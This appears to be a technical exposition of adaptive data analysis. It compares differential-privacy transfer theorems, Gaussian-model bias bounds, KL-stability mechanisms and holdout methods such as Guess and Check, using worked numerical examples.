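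When the analyst asks many queries, the losses from the answers add up. The mean of the total grows in proportion to the number of answers k, but the standard deviation grows only like √k, because the random parts of the losses partly cancel. While the mean is still small, the ε for k answers is therefore about √k times the ε for one. This rule is called composition. It also holds when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, because the limits on each loss are the same whatever those answers were. Dwork and colleagues point out that older notions of algorithmic stability don't combine in this way.

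### The privacy level of the running example

Suppose that every query averages values between 0 and 1. The standard deviation per record is then at most 0.5, so σ² is at most 0.000025, and the usual noise variance of 20σ² is 0.0005. (All errors in this version of the example are half as large as before, because σ is 0.005 instead of 0.01.)

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant due to Bun and Steinke, makes the accounting easy. It describes the privacy loss by one number, ρ, and requires the loss to have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The values of ρ for successive answers simply add up. For k averages, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, give the total as

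ρ = k/(2n²w²).

With n = 10,000, k = 400 and w² = 0.0005, ρ is 0.004. A standard conversion, which Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, also use, turns this into

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ log(1/δ)),

or about 0.47 for δ = 10⁻⁶. A slightly sharper conversion in Jung and colleagues lowers it to 0.44. Adding up the ε values of the 400 answers one by one would have given 9.4, which protects nobody, since it lets probabilities change by a factor of about 12,000.

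With an ε of 0.47, reading all 400 answers can change the odds between two candidates for a patient's record by a factor of at most about 1.6, apart from the one-in-a-million exception. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely could become at most about 62% sure of either. The answers usually reveal much less, because the total privacy loss has a standard deviation of 0.09, and 0.47 is more than five standard deviations above its mean.

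An attacker who knows 9,999 of the 10,000 records and sees one exact average can find the last person's value by subtraction. If the average is noisy, the same calculation multiplies the noise by 10,000, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 224. Using all 400 queries on that one person reduces this to 11, which is still large for a value that lies between 0 and 1.

### From the sample to the population

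Differential privacy limits what the answers reveal about individual records, whereas the analyst cares about errors in the conclusions. The *transfer theorem* connects the two. Bassily and colleagues show, roughly, that for queries with sensitivity 1/n, if all the answers are very likely to be within α/8 of the empirical answers and the mechanism is differentially private with ε = α/64 and a small enough δ, then all the answers are within α of the population values with probability at least 1−β.

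The first condition concerns only the noise. In the example, the largest of the 400 noise values is below 0.086 with 95% probability.

The second condition limits overfitting, because an analyst who sees only private answers must choose her queries privately too. Nothing that she computes from the answers can reveal more about a record than the answers themselves do. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the mechanism and the analyst as one private algorithm, which takes a dataset and outputs a query q. A swap of records shows why q cannot fit the sample much:

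1. Replace the i-th record, xᵢ, with a fresh record from the population, and then run the whole interaction. The analyst now chooses q without any information about xᵢ, so q(xᵢ) is on average equal to the population value of q.
2. Put xᵢ back and run the interaction again. By the definition of privacy, no outcome becomes more likely by more than a factor of e^ε, plus δ. The average of q(xᵢ) can therefore rise to at most e^ε times its earlier value, plus δ.
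3. The same holds for every record. Since q is never above 1, the empirical answer exceeds the population value by at most e^ε − 1 + δ on average, and a similar argument covers the other direction.

With ε = 0.47, this limits the bias to 0.6, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. But a mechanism satisfies the definition for many pairs of ε and δ. The noise in the example also satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.036, and the swap then limits the bias to 0.036. The corresponding bound in the Gaussian model is 0.022. The two approaches therefore give similar bounds on average bias, and most of the difference between them comes from requiring a bound that holds with high probability.

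### Many imagined copies

A small average bias still allows large errors on rare datasets. Bassily and colleagues rule these out with a thought experiment. Suppose the mechanism gives at least one answer with an error above α in 1% of interactions. The mechanism and the analyst run in full on each of 100 independent datasets. A monitor who knows the population reads all 100 transcripts and picks the query whose answer is furthest from the truth.

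With 63% probability, at least one of the 100 runs contains an error above α, so the query the monitor picks has a large error on average. The released answers are close to the empirical answers on their own samples, so the gap between this query's empirical answer and its population value must also be large on average. Yet the monitor's procedure is as private as a single run, because changing one record affects only one of the 100 transcripts. A version of the swap argument therefore limits the average gap to e^ε − 1 + 100δ. If ε and δ are small enough, this limit contradicts the large average gap, so the mechanism must fail less than 1% of the time.

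For a failure probability of β, the proof uses about 1/β copies, which multiplies δ by about 1/β but does not change ε. This requires little extra noise, because the noise needed for a given ε grows only like √log(1/δ).

Bassily and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't require accurate answers. If a private algorithm outputs one query with sensitivity 1/n, the query's empirical answer is within 18ε of its population value, except with probability δ/ε. The theorem requires ε below 1/3 and a large enough sample. In this version, the monitor has to find the largest gap between the empirical answers and the population values. Picking the largest outright would depend too directly on the records, so the monitor selects privately with the *exponential mechanism*, which draws a query at random with probability proportional to exp(ε · gap/Δ). Queries with large gaps are then far more likely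 to be selected, but one record can change the probabilities only slightly. The selection raises the total privacy parameter from ε to 2ε.

The argument gives these theorems large constants. Because ε is α/64, guaranteeing an error within ±0.1 requires ε = 0.0016. For 400 queries and 95% confidence, this guarantee requires on the order of ten million records.

### Redrawing the dataset

Jung and colleagues found a proof that needs no monitor and gives much better constants. Instead, they imagine replacing the dataset, after the interaction ends, with a new one drawn from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of datasets given the transcript. Each pair of dataset and transcript is exactly as likely as before, so any property relating the two is as likely to hold for the redrawn dataset as for the original.

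In particular, the released answers must also be close to the empirical answers on the redrawn dataset. Since the answers were fixed before the redraw, they can be reliably close only if each one is near the average over the posterior. If all the answers are within α of the empirical answers except with probability β, then they are within α + c of their posterior averages except with probability β/c, for any c > 0. This half of the proof doesn't use privacy.

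The other half shows that the posterior average of a query is close to its population value. The difference between them is the conditional bias b from the Gaussian model, so both approaches end up bounding the same quantity. Wang and colleagues calculate it from covariances. Jung and colleagues use privacy, which prevents the transcript from making any group of records much more likely in the sample than in the population. The conditional bias is therefore at most e^ε − 1 + 2d for every query in the transcript, except with probability δ/d, for any d > 0. Adding the two halves gives an error of at most

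α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d,

except with probability β/c + δ/d.

For 400 queries, guaranteeing ±0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 170,000 records with added noise. Splitting the data into 400 parts would take about 194,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded values, so adding noise needs fewer records. With 10,000 records, both guarantees are nearly useless. The theorem's best guarantee is about ±0.41, which requires noise with nearly twice the standard deviation used in the example, and splitting gives ±0.44. For the noise used in the example, the theorem guarantees ±0.51, which is worse than the ±0.5 from ignoring the data and answering 0.5 every time.

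Jung and colleagues suspect that part of this is slack in the proof, caused by a trade-off between c and the failure probabilities that resembles Markov's inequality. They could not remove this trade-off for δ > 0 without losing more elsewhere.

### How the error rate improved

The rate for Gaussian noise comes from another trade-off between two terms. The largest of k noise values is about w√(log k). The overfitting that privacy allows is about ε, which for small ε is √(k log(1/δ))/(nw), up to a constant. The product of the two does not depend on w, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Leaving out the factor for δ, the error in all k answers is then of order

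(k log k)^(1/4)/√n.

Up to logarithmic factors, the noise that achieves this is on the same scale as in the Gaussian model.

Dwork and colleagues needed about √k (log k)^(3/2)/α^(5/2) records for an error of α. Equivalently, their error is about k^(1/5)(log k)^(3/5)/n^(2/5), which falls more slowly as the dataset grows. Some of the logarithms come from Laplace noise, whose heavier tails make the largest of k noise values grow like log k. The extra power of α came from the proof. Their transfer theorem required δ to be as small as (β/k)^(1/α), so log(1/δ) grew like 1/α. Bassily and colleagues need only a δ of order αβ. Ignoring constants, the error for 10,000 records and 400 queries drops from 0.24 in the first analysis to 0.07 with Gaussian noise.

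The factor of log k remains because the mechanism has to limit the largest of k noise values, and Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Dagan and Kur (2021), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, trace how this factor shrank. For a given privacy level, the largest error with Gaussian noise includes a factor of √(log k). Steinke and Ullman reduced it to √(log log k) by adding a step that corrects the worst answers, and Ganesh and Zhao reduced it to √(log log log k) by also changing the shape of the noise. Dagan and Kur removed it with noise that never exceeds a fixed limit R, which makes the error for adaptive queries of order k^(1/4)/√n, apart from a factor that depends on α and β.

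Uniform noise is also bounded, but it gives poor privacy. Replacing a record can shift the range of possible answers by 0.0001, and an answer at the edge of one dataset's range is impossible under the other. With a noise variance of 0.0005, an attacker who uses all 400 queries on such a shift has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer that rules out one of the datasets, so δ could not be below 0.4. To avoid this, the density has to fall to zero at the limits, but not so steeply that small shifts change the likelihood too much there. One density that works is proportional to exp(−1/(1−η²)²), where η is the noise divided by R.

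The mechanism always keeps every answer within R of the empirical answer. In a standard setting, Dagan and Kur calculate that it can answer about twice as many queries as Gaussian noise. Their general theorem is less helpful at this scale because it only covers values of δ down to exp(−k/((log k)²(log log k)⁴)), which is 0.34 for 400 queries. The case for using bounded noise on small problems therefore rests on the numerical calculations, and it applies only to limiting the largest error. Gaussian noise is still the best choice for limiting bias at a given noise variance.

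The transfer theorem limits how accurate this approach can be. Keeping k private answers within α of the sample takes about √k/(αε) records. The theorem requires ε to be about α, so the approach needs about √k/α² records. Smith reports a matching lower bound. If a record can take enough possible values, any mechanism whose answers stay close to both the sample and the population has error at least of order k^(1/4)/√n. The reweighting mechanism from 2026 gets below this rate because its answers don't have to stay close to the sample average.

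### The same noise under two proofs

The mechanism is the same under either proof, but the two proofs make different assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that each proof covers some queries that the other does not.

In the blood test example, the bias bound holds but differential privacy does not. Privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however implausible, and the Gaussian measurements have no upper limit. Replacing one patient with an imaginary one whose value is 5,000 higher raises the average over 10,000 patients by 0.5. That is eleven times the standard deviation of the noise, so the two datasets are easy to tell apart. Larger replacements make this even easier, so no finite ε holds with a δ below 1. The bias bound averages over datasets drawn from the population, which practically never produces such a patient, so the squared bias is still at most 19.05σ².

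A curator could restore privacy by clipping each record's value to the range from −4 to +4 before averaging. The sensitivity is then 0.0008, and the same noise gives an ε of about 1.9 for 400 answers at δ = 10⁻⁶. Clipping hardly changes the averages of standard Gaussian measurements, but the curator has to know roughly where the data lie.

The bias bound does not protect individuals. In the Gaussian model, one exact answer can add at most σ² to the squared bias of a later query, but that answer completely exposes a patient to someone who knows all the other records.

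Differential privacy also covers some cases that the Gaussian model leaves out. It allows any distribution of bounded records, including those where an analyst could encode a whole dataset in the last digits of an exact average. Bassily and colleagues extend the transfer theorem to any query with low sensitivity, including queries that are not averages of one fixed function, such as the lowest error rate that any small decision tree achieves on the sample.

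With pure privacy, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the last algorithm in the chain can be of any kind, even one that is not private, and its usual statistical guarantees still hold in a weaker form. When that paper appeared, a comparable result for δ > 0 existed only for algorithms that output a bounded function. But pure privacy requires far more noise, because its ε grows in proportion to k. In the example, 400 answers with a total ε of 0.47 would need Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.022 for the Gaussian noise.

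Designers can also combine private components without proving a new theorem about overfitting each time. Allouah and Duchi do this for benchmarks that rank AI models on several criteria. Their mechanism privately tests whether a new model improves on the earlier ones under some weighting of the criteria, and releases its scores with Gaussian noise only if it does. Composition gives the total privacy level, and the transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues uses that level to guarantee accuracy on fresh data. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only as log k, where k is the number of models. But once the number of criteria is of order log k, every mechanism needs a test set of order at least √k.

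### Choosing between the analyses

The numbers in the table are for 10,000 records, 400 earlier queries with values between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise with variance 0.0005.

| | Bias analysis (Wang and colleagues; Russo and Zou) | Privacy analysis (Bassily and colleagues; Jung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | May be unbounded, but the empirical answers must be jointly Gaussian | Independent records from any population |
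| Queries | Sampling variance of at most σ² | One record can change the answer by at most a known amount, such as 1/n |
| Guarantee | Expected squared error of each answer | All errors at once, with high probability |
| Growth of the error with k | k^(1/4)/√n | (k log k)^(1/4)/√n, or k^(1/4)/√n with bounded noise |
| Error in the example | 0.032 (root mean square) | ±0.51 with 95% confidence |
| Protection of individuals | None | ε = 0.47 at δ = 10⁻⁶ |

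The two errors in the table measure different things. A fairer comparison assumes the Gaussian model and requires all 400 answers to be within the error bound at once, with 95% confidence. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the empirical answers and bounding the largest noise value then gives an error of ±0.23, which reduces the ratio between the two errors from about 16 to about 2.2. Most of the original gap therefore comes from the stronger requirement, and the rest comes from the weaker assumptions and the slack in the privacy proof.

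An analyst who works with physical measurements and wants to know the typical error of her final answer gains little from the privacy analysis, because the bias analysis gives a much smaller figure for that error, provided that the Gaussian model is reasonable for her queries. A contest organiser who must guarantee the accuracy of every published score for any population needs the privacy analysis and a test set of hundreds of thousands of examples.

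A hospital that shares patient data may already have to add noise to protect patients' privacy, and the same noise also protects against overfitting. The hospital can report ε to the patients and, if the Gaussian model fits, the smaller error from the bias analysis to the researchers. But it cannot release the last answer without noise, or publish all the exact answers after the analysis ends, because either would end the privacy guarantee, even though the bias bound for the earlier choices would still hold.

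## What if the data are not Gaussian or the queries differ in spread?

The bias analysis requires jointly Gaussian answers. The privacy analysis scales the noise to the largest change one record could make to an answer, even if hardly any records would change it that much. For a query about a disease that affects 1% of patients, that much noise can hide the answer completely. If the records are independent, plain Gaussian noise can avoid both problems.

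### Bounded queries need no Gaussian assumption

Suppose every query averages a function f with values between 0 and 1, and the records are independent but may follow any distribution. The information argument still limits the bias, but we have to calculate how much the answers reveal in a different way. The calculation uses the divergence D(P‖Q) from that argument, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two Gaussians with the same variance w² and means a distance m apart, it equals m²/(2w²).

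A mechanism has *KL stability* ε if replacing any one record changes the distribution of its output by a KL divergence of at most ε. Let k be the number of noisy answers before the last query, 400 in the example. The bound then takes four steps:

1. Replacing a record changes an average by at most 1/n, so one noisy answer has KL stability 1/(2n²w²).
2. The divergences of successive answers add up, even if the analyst adapts, so k answers have KL stability k/(2n²w²).
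3. Because the records are independent, the answers carry at most n times this much information about the dataset, or k/(2nw²) nats.
4. An average of n independent values between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ² = 1/(4n), whatever their distribution. The squared bias is at most 2σ² times the information, which is k/(4n²w²).

With 10,000 records and a noise variance of 0.0005, the information is at most 40 nats and the bias is at most 0.045. The Gaussian model's simple bound on the squared bias, kσ⁴/w², equals k/(16n²w²) when σ² = 1/(4n). This is a quarter of the squared-bias bound above, so it limits the bias to 0.022.

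In the Gaussian model, we could bound the information in each answer separately because earlier answers never increased the variance of the next one. With other data, earlier answers can increase it. Feldman and Steinke give an example in which the analyst has learned that the next empirical answer is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. An answer with noise of variance 1 would then reveal about 0.11 nats, whereas the calculation from KL stability gives only 1/(2n), or 0.00005 nats. The smaller figure is still valid as part of the total, because the bound in step 3 covers all the answers together and needs independence only before the first one. Histories that leave the analyst in this position must therefore be rare.

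### Averaging over the records

The missing factor of four comes from step 1, which assumes that the old record lies at one end of the range and its replacement at the other. Feldman and Steinke use a milder measure, *average leave-one-out KL stability*. They remove each record in turn, calculate the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it, and average the n results. This average must be at most ε for every dataset.

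Removing record i changes the empirical answer φ by (f(xᵢ) − φ)/(n−1). The average squared change is v/(n−1)², where v is the variance of f across the records in the dataset. Since v is at most 1/4 for values between 0 and 1, each answer contributes at most about 1/(8n²w²), a quarter of the earlier figure. The total information falls to 10 nats, and the bound on the squared bias becomes k/(16n²w²), apart from a factor of 1.0002. This is the simple bound from the Gaussian model, but it holds for any distribution of independent records.

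Without the Gaussian assumption, the remaining variance is no longer guaranteed to be at most σ², but the inequality of Rogers and colleagues limits the squared error of the empirical answer to 24.2σ². Adding 20σ² for the noise gives a root-mean-square error of 0.033, compared with 0.032 in the Gaussian model. The exact worst case and the form of the least favourable query still depend on the Gaussian model.

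Averaging over records is useful only because the averages add up from one answer to the next. This follows from the chain rule, which splits the divergence for two answers into the divergence for the first and the average divergence for the second. The mechanism computes the first answer from the full dataset, so its distribution does not depend on which record we then remove, and we can average over the records for each possible first answer. Wang, Lei and Fienberg had proposed a measure that averages over random datasets as well as over records, but Feldman and Steinke point out that it does not add up in this way. Once the analyst has seen an answer, the records are no longer independent given what she knows, so an average over independent draws does not bound the divergence for the second answer.

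The step from stability to information, step 3 above, works as follows:

1. The chain rule splits the information in the answers into n parts. Part i is what the answers reveal about record i to someone who already knows records 1 to i−1.
2. Because the records are independent, this part can only grow if that person also knows all the later records.
3. With every other record known, the part equals the average KL divergence between the output for each possible value of record i and the mixture of those outputs. The mixture is the reference that makes this average smallest, so replacing it with the output for the dataset without record i can only increase the result.
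4. The n parts together are therefore at most n times the average leave-one-out stability.

### Noise scaled to each query

The average movement depends on v, so a query whose values hardly vary needs less noise. Feldman and Steinke build this into the mechanism. For the j-th query, it computes the empirical answer and the variance vⱼ of the query's values across the records in the dataset, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance

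max(vⱼ/t, 1/T), where t = n√(2 ln(2k)/k) and T = n²/k.

For 10,000 records and 400 queries, t is about 1,828 and T is 250,000. The table shows the noise for queries that measure the share of records with some property. The last column comes from the theorem below.

| Share with the property | Standard error of the exact answer | Standard deviation of the noise | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
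| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.0030 | 0.0070 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 0.0023 | 0.034 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0020 | 0.029 |

Above its minimum of 1/T, the noise variance is about 5.5 times the sampling variance. This is close to 6σ², the noise variance that minimised a bound on the largest error in the Gaussian model. The fixed noise in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.022, more than twice the 1% share that the third query measures.

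Reducing the noise barely raises the bound on how much information the answers reveal. If all 400 answers had the noise of the first row, 0.012, the bound would be 37 nats. For the calibrated mechanism it is 38 nats for any mixture of queries, according to the sharper version of the paper's stability bound. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. Removing one of them changes the share by 0.000099, but removing one of the other 9,900 changes it by only 0.000001. The average squared change is about a hundredth of that for a sick patient, so noise with a much smaller variance hides a typical removal equally well.

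The sick patients get much less protection than the average suggests. Feldman and Steinke warn that their measure is no substitute for differential privacy, because it cannot distinguish a mechanism that protects everybody well from one that exposes one person and protects everyone else very well. Exposing one patient's record may greatly harm that patient even though it has little effect on statistical accuracy.

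The noise needs a minimum because its size also depends on the data. Suppose exactly one record has the property. Without a minimum, removing that record would reduce both the variance and the noise to zero, so the answer would always be exactly 0. The KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the record would then be infinite.

Their main theorem bounds the largest error among all k answers after dividing each error by a scale suited to its query. Let sⱼ be the standard deviation of the j-th query's values in the population, and let

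τ = √(√(2k ln 2k)/n).

Each answer's scaled error is its error divided by τsⱼ or τ², whichever is larger, and the largest scaled error averages at most 4. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, each answer is as accurate as if it came from n/√k fresh records. In the example, that would be 500 records, compared with 25 for each query if the analyst split the data.

An analyst might pick a query whose values vary more in the sample than in the population, and the mechanism would then add too much noise. Fixed noise avoids this problem, but here the proof has to deal with it. Feldman and Steinke use the bound on information again to show that this cannot increase the noise much. On average, the squared ratio of the sample's standard deviation to the larger of sⱼ and τ is at most 3.

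### What the theorem leaves open

At this sample size the theorem guarantees little. In the example τ is 0.086, so the bound on the average error for a 1% share is 0.034, more than three times the share. Reducing that bound to 0.005 would take about 460,000 records. Much of the 0.034 comes from the proof, since the noise in the answer is only 0.0023.

The guarantee also holds only on average over datasets. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound that holds with 90% confidence, but that bound is ten times larger. For rare events, Feldman and Steinke show that if an error has probability δ when the chosen query is evaluated on fresh data, its probability on the reused data is at most (I + ln 2)/ln(1/δ), where I is the information in the answers. Suppose the answers carry 10 nats, as with the fixed noise of the earlier example, and an analyst wants at most a 5% chance of a false discovery.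 She would need an ordinary p-value below about 10⁻⁹³, which corresponds to an estimate some 20 standard errors from zero.

Another weakness is that the minimum noise depends on the query's range. If only 0.1% of the records have a property, the noise is twice as large as the share itself. An earlier algorithm by the same two researchers largely avoids this limit and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It takes an approximate median of averages from different parts of the data, and its analysis uses differential privacy, but the calibrated mechanism is much simpler.

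### Which records the answers make more likely

Shenfeld and Ligett give a high-probability guarantee for plain Gaussian noise that also covers queries with no upper limit on their values. They start from the covariance formula, in which K(x) is the Bayes factor of record x, its probability given the answers divided by its probability in the population. The formula holds because the expected value of a query q on the sample, given the answers, is the population average of K(x)q(x). Since K averages 1 over the population, subtracting the population value of q leaves the covariance of q and K.

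The conditional bias of any query is at most its standard deviation per record times the standard deviation of K, by the same inequality as in the Gaussian model. A query proportional to K reaches this limit. In the blood-test example, K has a standard deviation of about 0.2 after 400 exact answers. Patients who are one standard deviation above average on the most harmful score are then expected to be about 20% more common in the sample than in the population. Adding noise with variance 20σ² to the answers reduces this to about 4%.

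Differential privacy keeps K close to 1 for every possible record. Shenfeld and Ligett need this only for typical records. Their property, *pairwise concentration*, limits the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the same answers under two datasets. The limit depends on the two datasets and on the queries the analyst asked. For Gaussian noise, it is the sum of the squared differences between the empirical answers on the two datasets, divided by 2w².

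If two datasets differ in one record, and both versions of that record come from the population, the squared difference between the query's answers on them averages 2V/n², where V is the variance of the query's values across the population. A privacy analysis would use the largest possible squared difference instead of this average, which is why V replaces the square of the range in the final result. The queries are also random, because the analyst chooses them based on noisy answers, so Shenfeld and Ligett had to prove that the limits for each round add up even when they are not known in advance.

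Their mechanism uses noise with a standard deviation proportional to √V·k^(1/4)/√n, the same scale as in the Gaussian model. They give two conditions under which all k answers are within α of their population values with high probability:

- If every query has variance at most V and its values span a range of at most Δ, the number of records must be of order √k·max(Δ/α, V/α²), times a logarithmic factor.
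- If the values of every query are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter V, the number must be of order √k·V/α², again times a logarithmic factor. The range can be infinite.

Differential privacy requires order √k·Δ²/α² records in the first case and gives no guarantee in the second. For a disease that affects 1% of patients and a tolerance of 0.005, V/α² is 396 while Δ²/α² is 40,000. The remaining dependence on Δ is unavoidable because it applies even to queries fixed in advance. In the second case, a curator can use the blood tests without clipping them, and the answers need not be jointly Gaussian. Heavy-tailed data, such as incomes, may not satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition.

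These results describe how the required sample size grows, but they are of little use for a dataset of 10,000 records. For 400 queries with V = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the second expression gives about 23,000 records, which must still be multiplied by a constant well above 1. The exact versions of both theorems also assume that the analyst asks at least 2n queries, or 20,000 for this dataset.

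The mechanism needs a bound on each query's variance in advance, whereas Feldman and Steinke's gets the variance from the data. Shenfeld and Ligett find that if one bound is too high, the answer to that query becomes less accurate and the others slightly more accurate. If the bound is too low, that answer gets too little noise and the errors of later answers grow, though one such mistake has a limited effect. For example, if the true variance of one of 400 queries is four times the assumed value, its answer contributes four times as much as planned to the squared bias of later queries, but the total for all 400 rises by less than 1%.

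By the covariance formula, a query uncorrelated with K has no bias, so keeping queries uncorrelated with K could also protect against overfitting without relying on noise. Shenfeld and Ligett suggest that a better bound might therefore hold for an analyst who forgets part of what she has seen, but they leave this for future work.

### When the records depend on one another

The results so far in this section assume independent records. Daily measurements of one patient or the incomes of people in the same household are not independent, and with enough dependence even a query fixed in advance can be impossible to answer accurately. Suppose all the records in a dataset share one value. In one population that value is ½ or 0 with equal probability, and in another it is ½ or 1 with equal probability. A dataset in which every record is ½ is equally likely under both, but the population mean is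 ¼ in the first and ¾ in the second.

In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) follow Bassily and Freund in allowing only *concentrated* queries, whose empirical answer on a fresh dataset is within a small distance c of the population value, except with a small probability γ. If the analyst fixed all her queries in advance, the empirical answers would be accurate without added noise. They study how many concentrated queries a mechanism can answer when she chooses them adaptively. With n records and c about 1/√n, adding noise works for about n queries, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about n² when the records are independent, even though c is about the same in that case.

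The proof that noise can do no better uses an attack on a dataset with many duplicate records. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the dataset consists of 100 blocks of 100 identical records, and one hidden number determines the contents of every block. Suppose this number has a million possible values, giving a million possible datasets.

1. The analyst asks only about the first block. For each query, she gives every possible content of that block the value 0 or 1 at random, and gives all other records the value 0. The empirical answer is therefore 0 or 0.01, and it never misses the population value by more than 0.01. (A yes/no query on 10,000 independent records with a true share of 50% misses by more than that about 5% of the time.)
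2. She keeps a score for each of the million candidates, which rises when the candidate's value agrees with the noisy answer. Only the true candidate gains on average.
3. When one candidate has pulled ahead, she asks what share of the records belong to that candidate's dataset. If she has found the right one, the empirical answer is 1 and the population value is one in a million. This query is concentrated too, because a fresh dataset would almost never be the one she has identified.

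With a noise variance of 0.0005, an analyst can identify the dataset with roughly 95% probability using about 1,700 queries, and the error of the last answer is then close to 1. If the records were independent, the same noise would keep the bias after 1,700 answers below 0.046.

The attack succeeds because step 3 of the bounded-query calculation fails. Each record in this dataset has 99 identical copies, so someone who knows all the other records already knows it. That person learns nothing more about the record from the answers, so the sum over records is zero, even though the answers together reveal which of a million datasets the mechanism holds.

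For the positive result, Rapoport and colleagues compare the mechanism with a hypothetical one that adds the same noise to the population values. As long as the queries stay concentrated on the sample, the two mechanisms' answers to each query differ by at most c before noise is added. Over k queries, these differences add up as privacy losses do, to about c√k/w, which stays small while k is well below w²/c². If w is a small constant and c is 1/√n, the number of queries allowed is proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors. When the records are independent, the relevant difference is the shift from changing one record, which is only 1/n, so noise can protect about n² answers.

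Cohen and colleagues describe this gap as unavoidable under natural conditions, mainly that the mechanism adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to the empirical answer. A different kind of mechanism might therefore do better. Another approach is to limit the dependence between records directly, but Rapoport and colleagues object that such results depend on one particular measure of dependence, with no clear reason to prefer it over others.

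The bias bounds in the Gaussian model require only that the answers be jointly Gaussian with limited variance. The records need not be independent, so the bounds also hold for a time series whose averages meet those conditions. The mechanism must then set σ² to the true variance of the average. If each day's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, σ² is about three times what it would be for independent records. The noise variance and the bound on the squared error also triple, but the number of queries can still grow like n². The bounds do not apply to the attack on copied records because its empirical answers take only two values, which makes them far from Gaussian.

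## Does added noise pay off in practice?

In simulated analyses, Gaussian noise usually reduces error when many queries depend on earlier answers, but splitting the data can work better when only a few do. Liu and colleagues ran 17 programs on randomly generated data, including regressions and searches for the best of several options. They answered each program's queries in four ways: exactly, with Gaussian noise, from separate parts of the data, and with Thresholdout, which relies on a holdout set only when its answer differs from the training set's. With the programs' size parameters set to 1,000, Gaussian noise gave the lowest root-mean-square error in 12 of the 17 programs and tied for the lowest in another. With the parameters set to 10, Gaussian noise had the lowest error in only three programs, and Thresholdout had the lowest in ten.

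| Program, size 1,000 | Rounds | Exact answers | Splitting | Gaussian noise | Thresholdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query built from 1,000 fixed ones | 2 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Each query built on earlier answers | 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression by gradient descent | 1,000 | 0.216 | 0.209 | 0.014 | 0.210 |
| Search for the best option | 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.40 | 3.41 | 1.29 |

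In the last program, and in one other of the same kind, noise made the error larger than it was with exact answers.

### Why the number of rounds matters

If the analyst knows where each round of adaptivity begins, she can answer each round from its own part of the data. With r rounds, each part holds n/r records, so the squared error of an answer is rσ². With Gaussian noise, the bound in the running example is about 41σ² after 400 queries, however many rounds there are. Splitting is therefore better than adding noise up to about 40 rounds, but worse beyond that. In general, for k queries, the switch happens at about 2√k rounds.

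Simulations by Liu and colleagues with about 400 queries fit this pattern. Splitting did best with two rounds, and noise lowered the error with 400 rounds. The calculation also correctly predicts the better method in every row of the table. This includes the search for the best option, where there are up to a million queries and the calculation therefore favors splitting up to about 2,000 rounds. But it predicts the size of the difference poorly. For the two programs in the middle rows, it predicts that splitting has three to four times the error of noise, while the actual ratio was 1.4 for the first and 15 for logistic regression.

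Liu and colleagues choose a method by comparing √k with r√(log k), where k is the number of queries and r is the number of rounds. They split the data if √k is much larger, add noise if r√(log k) is much larger, and use Thresholdout if the two are close. The values are 20 and 5 for 401 queries in two rounds, which favors splitting, and 20 and 979 for 400 queries in 400 rounds, which favors noise. The rule ignores all constants, and Liu and colleagues call it a rough heuristic, but it gave the best method for most of their programs.

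### When proven intervals beat splitting

An analyst who needs confidence intervals has to rely on a proven bound on the error, which may be much larger than the actual error. Rogers and colleagues proved a bound for plain Gaussian noise that gives intervals valid for all the answers at once. Their theorem covers queries that average values between 0 and 1 over independent records from any population.

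The next table shows how many adaptive queries the theorem allows if every answer must be within ±0.1 with 95% confidence. The figures for splitting come from Hoeffding's inequality.

| Records | Queries with splitting | Queries with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 | 6 |
| 28,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 220 | about 930 |

Noise overtakes splitting at about 28,000 records. Below that, an analyst who wants guaranteed intervals of this width is better off splitting her data. If she can accept wider intervals, noise becomes the better choice with fewer records. For 400 queries on 10,000 records, the theorem of Rogers and colleagues guarantees ±0.26, while splitting guarantees ±0.44. The theorem of Jung and colleagues guarantees ±0.41. The Rogers theorem improves on this only at moderate confidence levels, because the part of its interval that covers overfitting grows like 1/√β, where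 β is the allowed probability of failure.

Rogers and colleagues say a major obstacle to using such bounds in practice is that they fail to beat simple baselines. They attribute this to proofs that lose constant factors that matter at realistic sample sizes, and to the requirement that the bounds hold even for an analyst who is trying to overfit.

### Guess and Check

Their alternative, called Guess and Check, lets the analyst use intervals that nobody has proved and tests them on data she cannot see. It divides the records at random into a guess set and a holdout set, and handles each query as follows:

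1. A mechanism of the analyst's choice, such as Gaussian noise, uses the guess set to propose an answer and an interval width.
2. Guess and Check computes the exact answer on the holdout set, along with a tolerance for that answer's own error.
3. If the two answers differ by no more than the proposed width minus the tolerance, it releases the proposal unchanged. The analyst learns only that her guess passed.
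4. Otherwise, it releases a rounded version of the holdout answer with the proposed width, and makes the tolerance larger for later queries. If even the holdout answer can't support that width, it stops.

The guarantee comes from counting the possible exchanges between the analyst and the holdout set. When a guess passes, the analyst learns nothing from the holdout set except that the guess was confirmed. The exchange is therefore determined by which guesses failed and which rounded answers she then received. If few guesses fail, few exchanges are possible, and a union bound covers them all.

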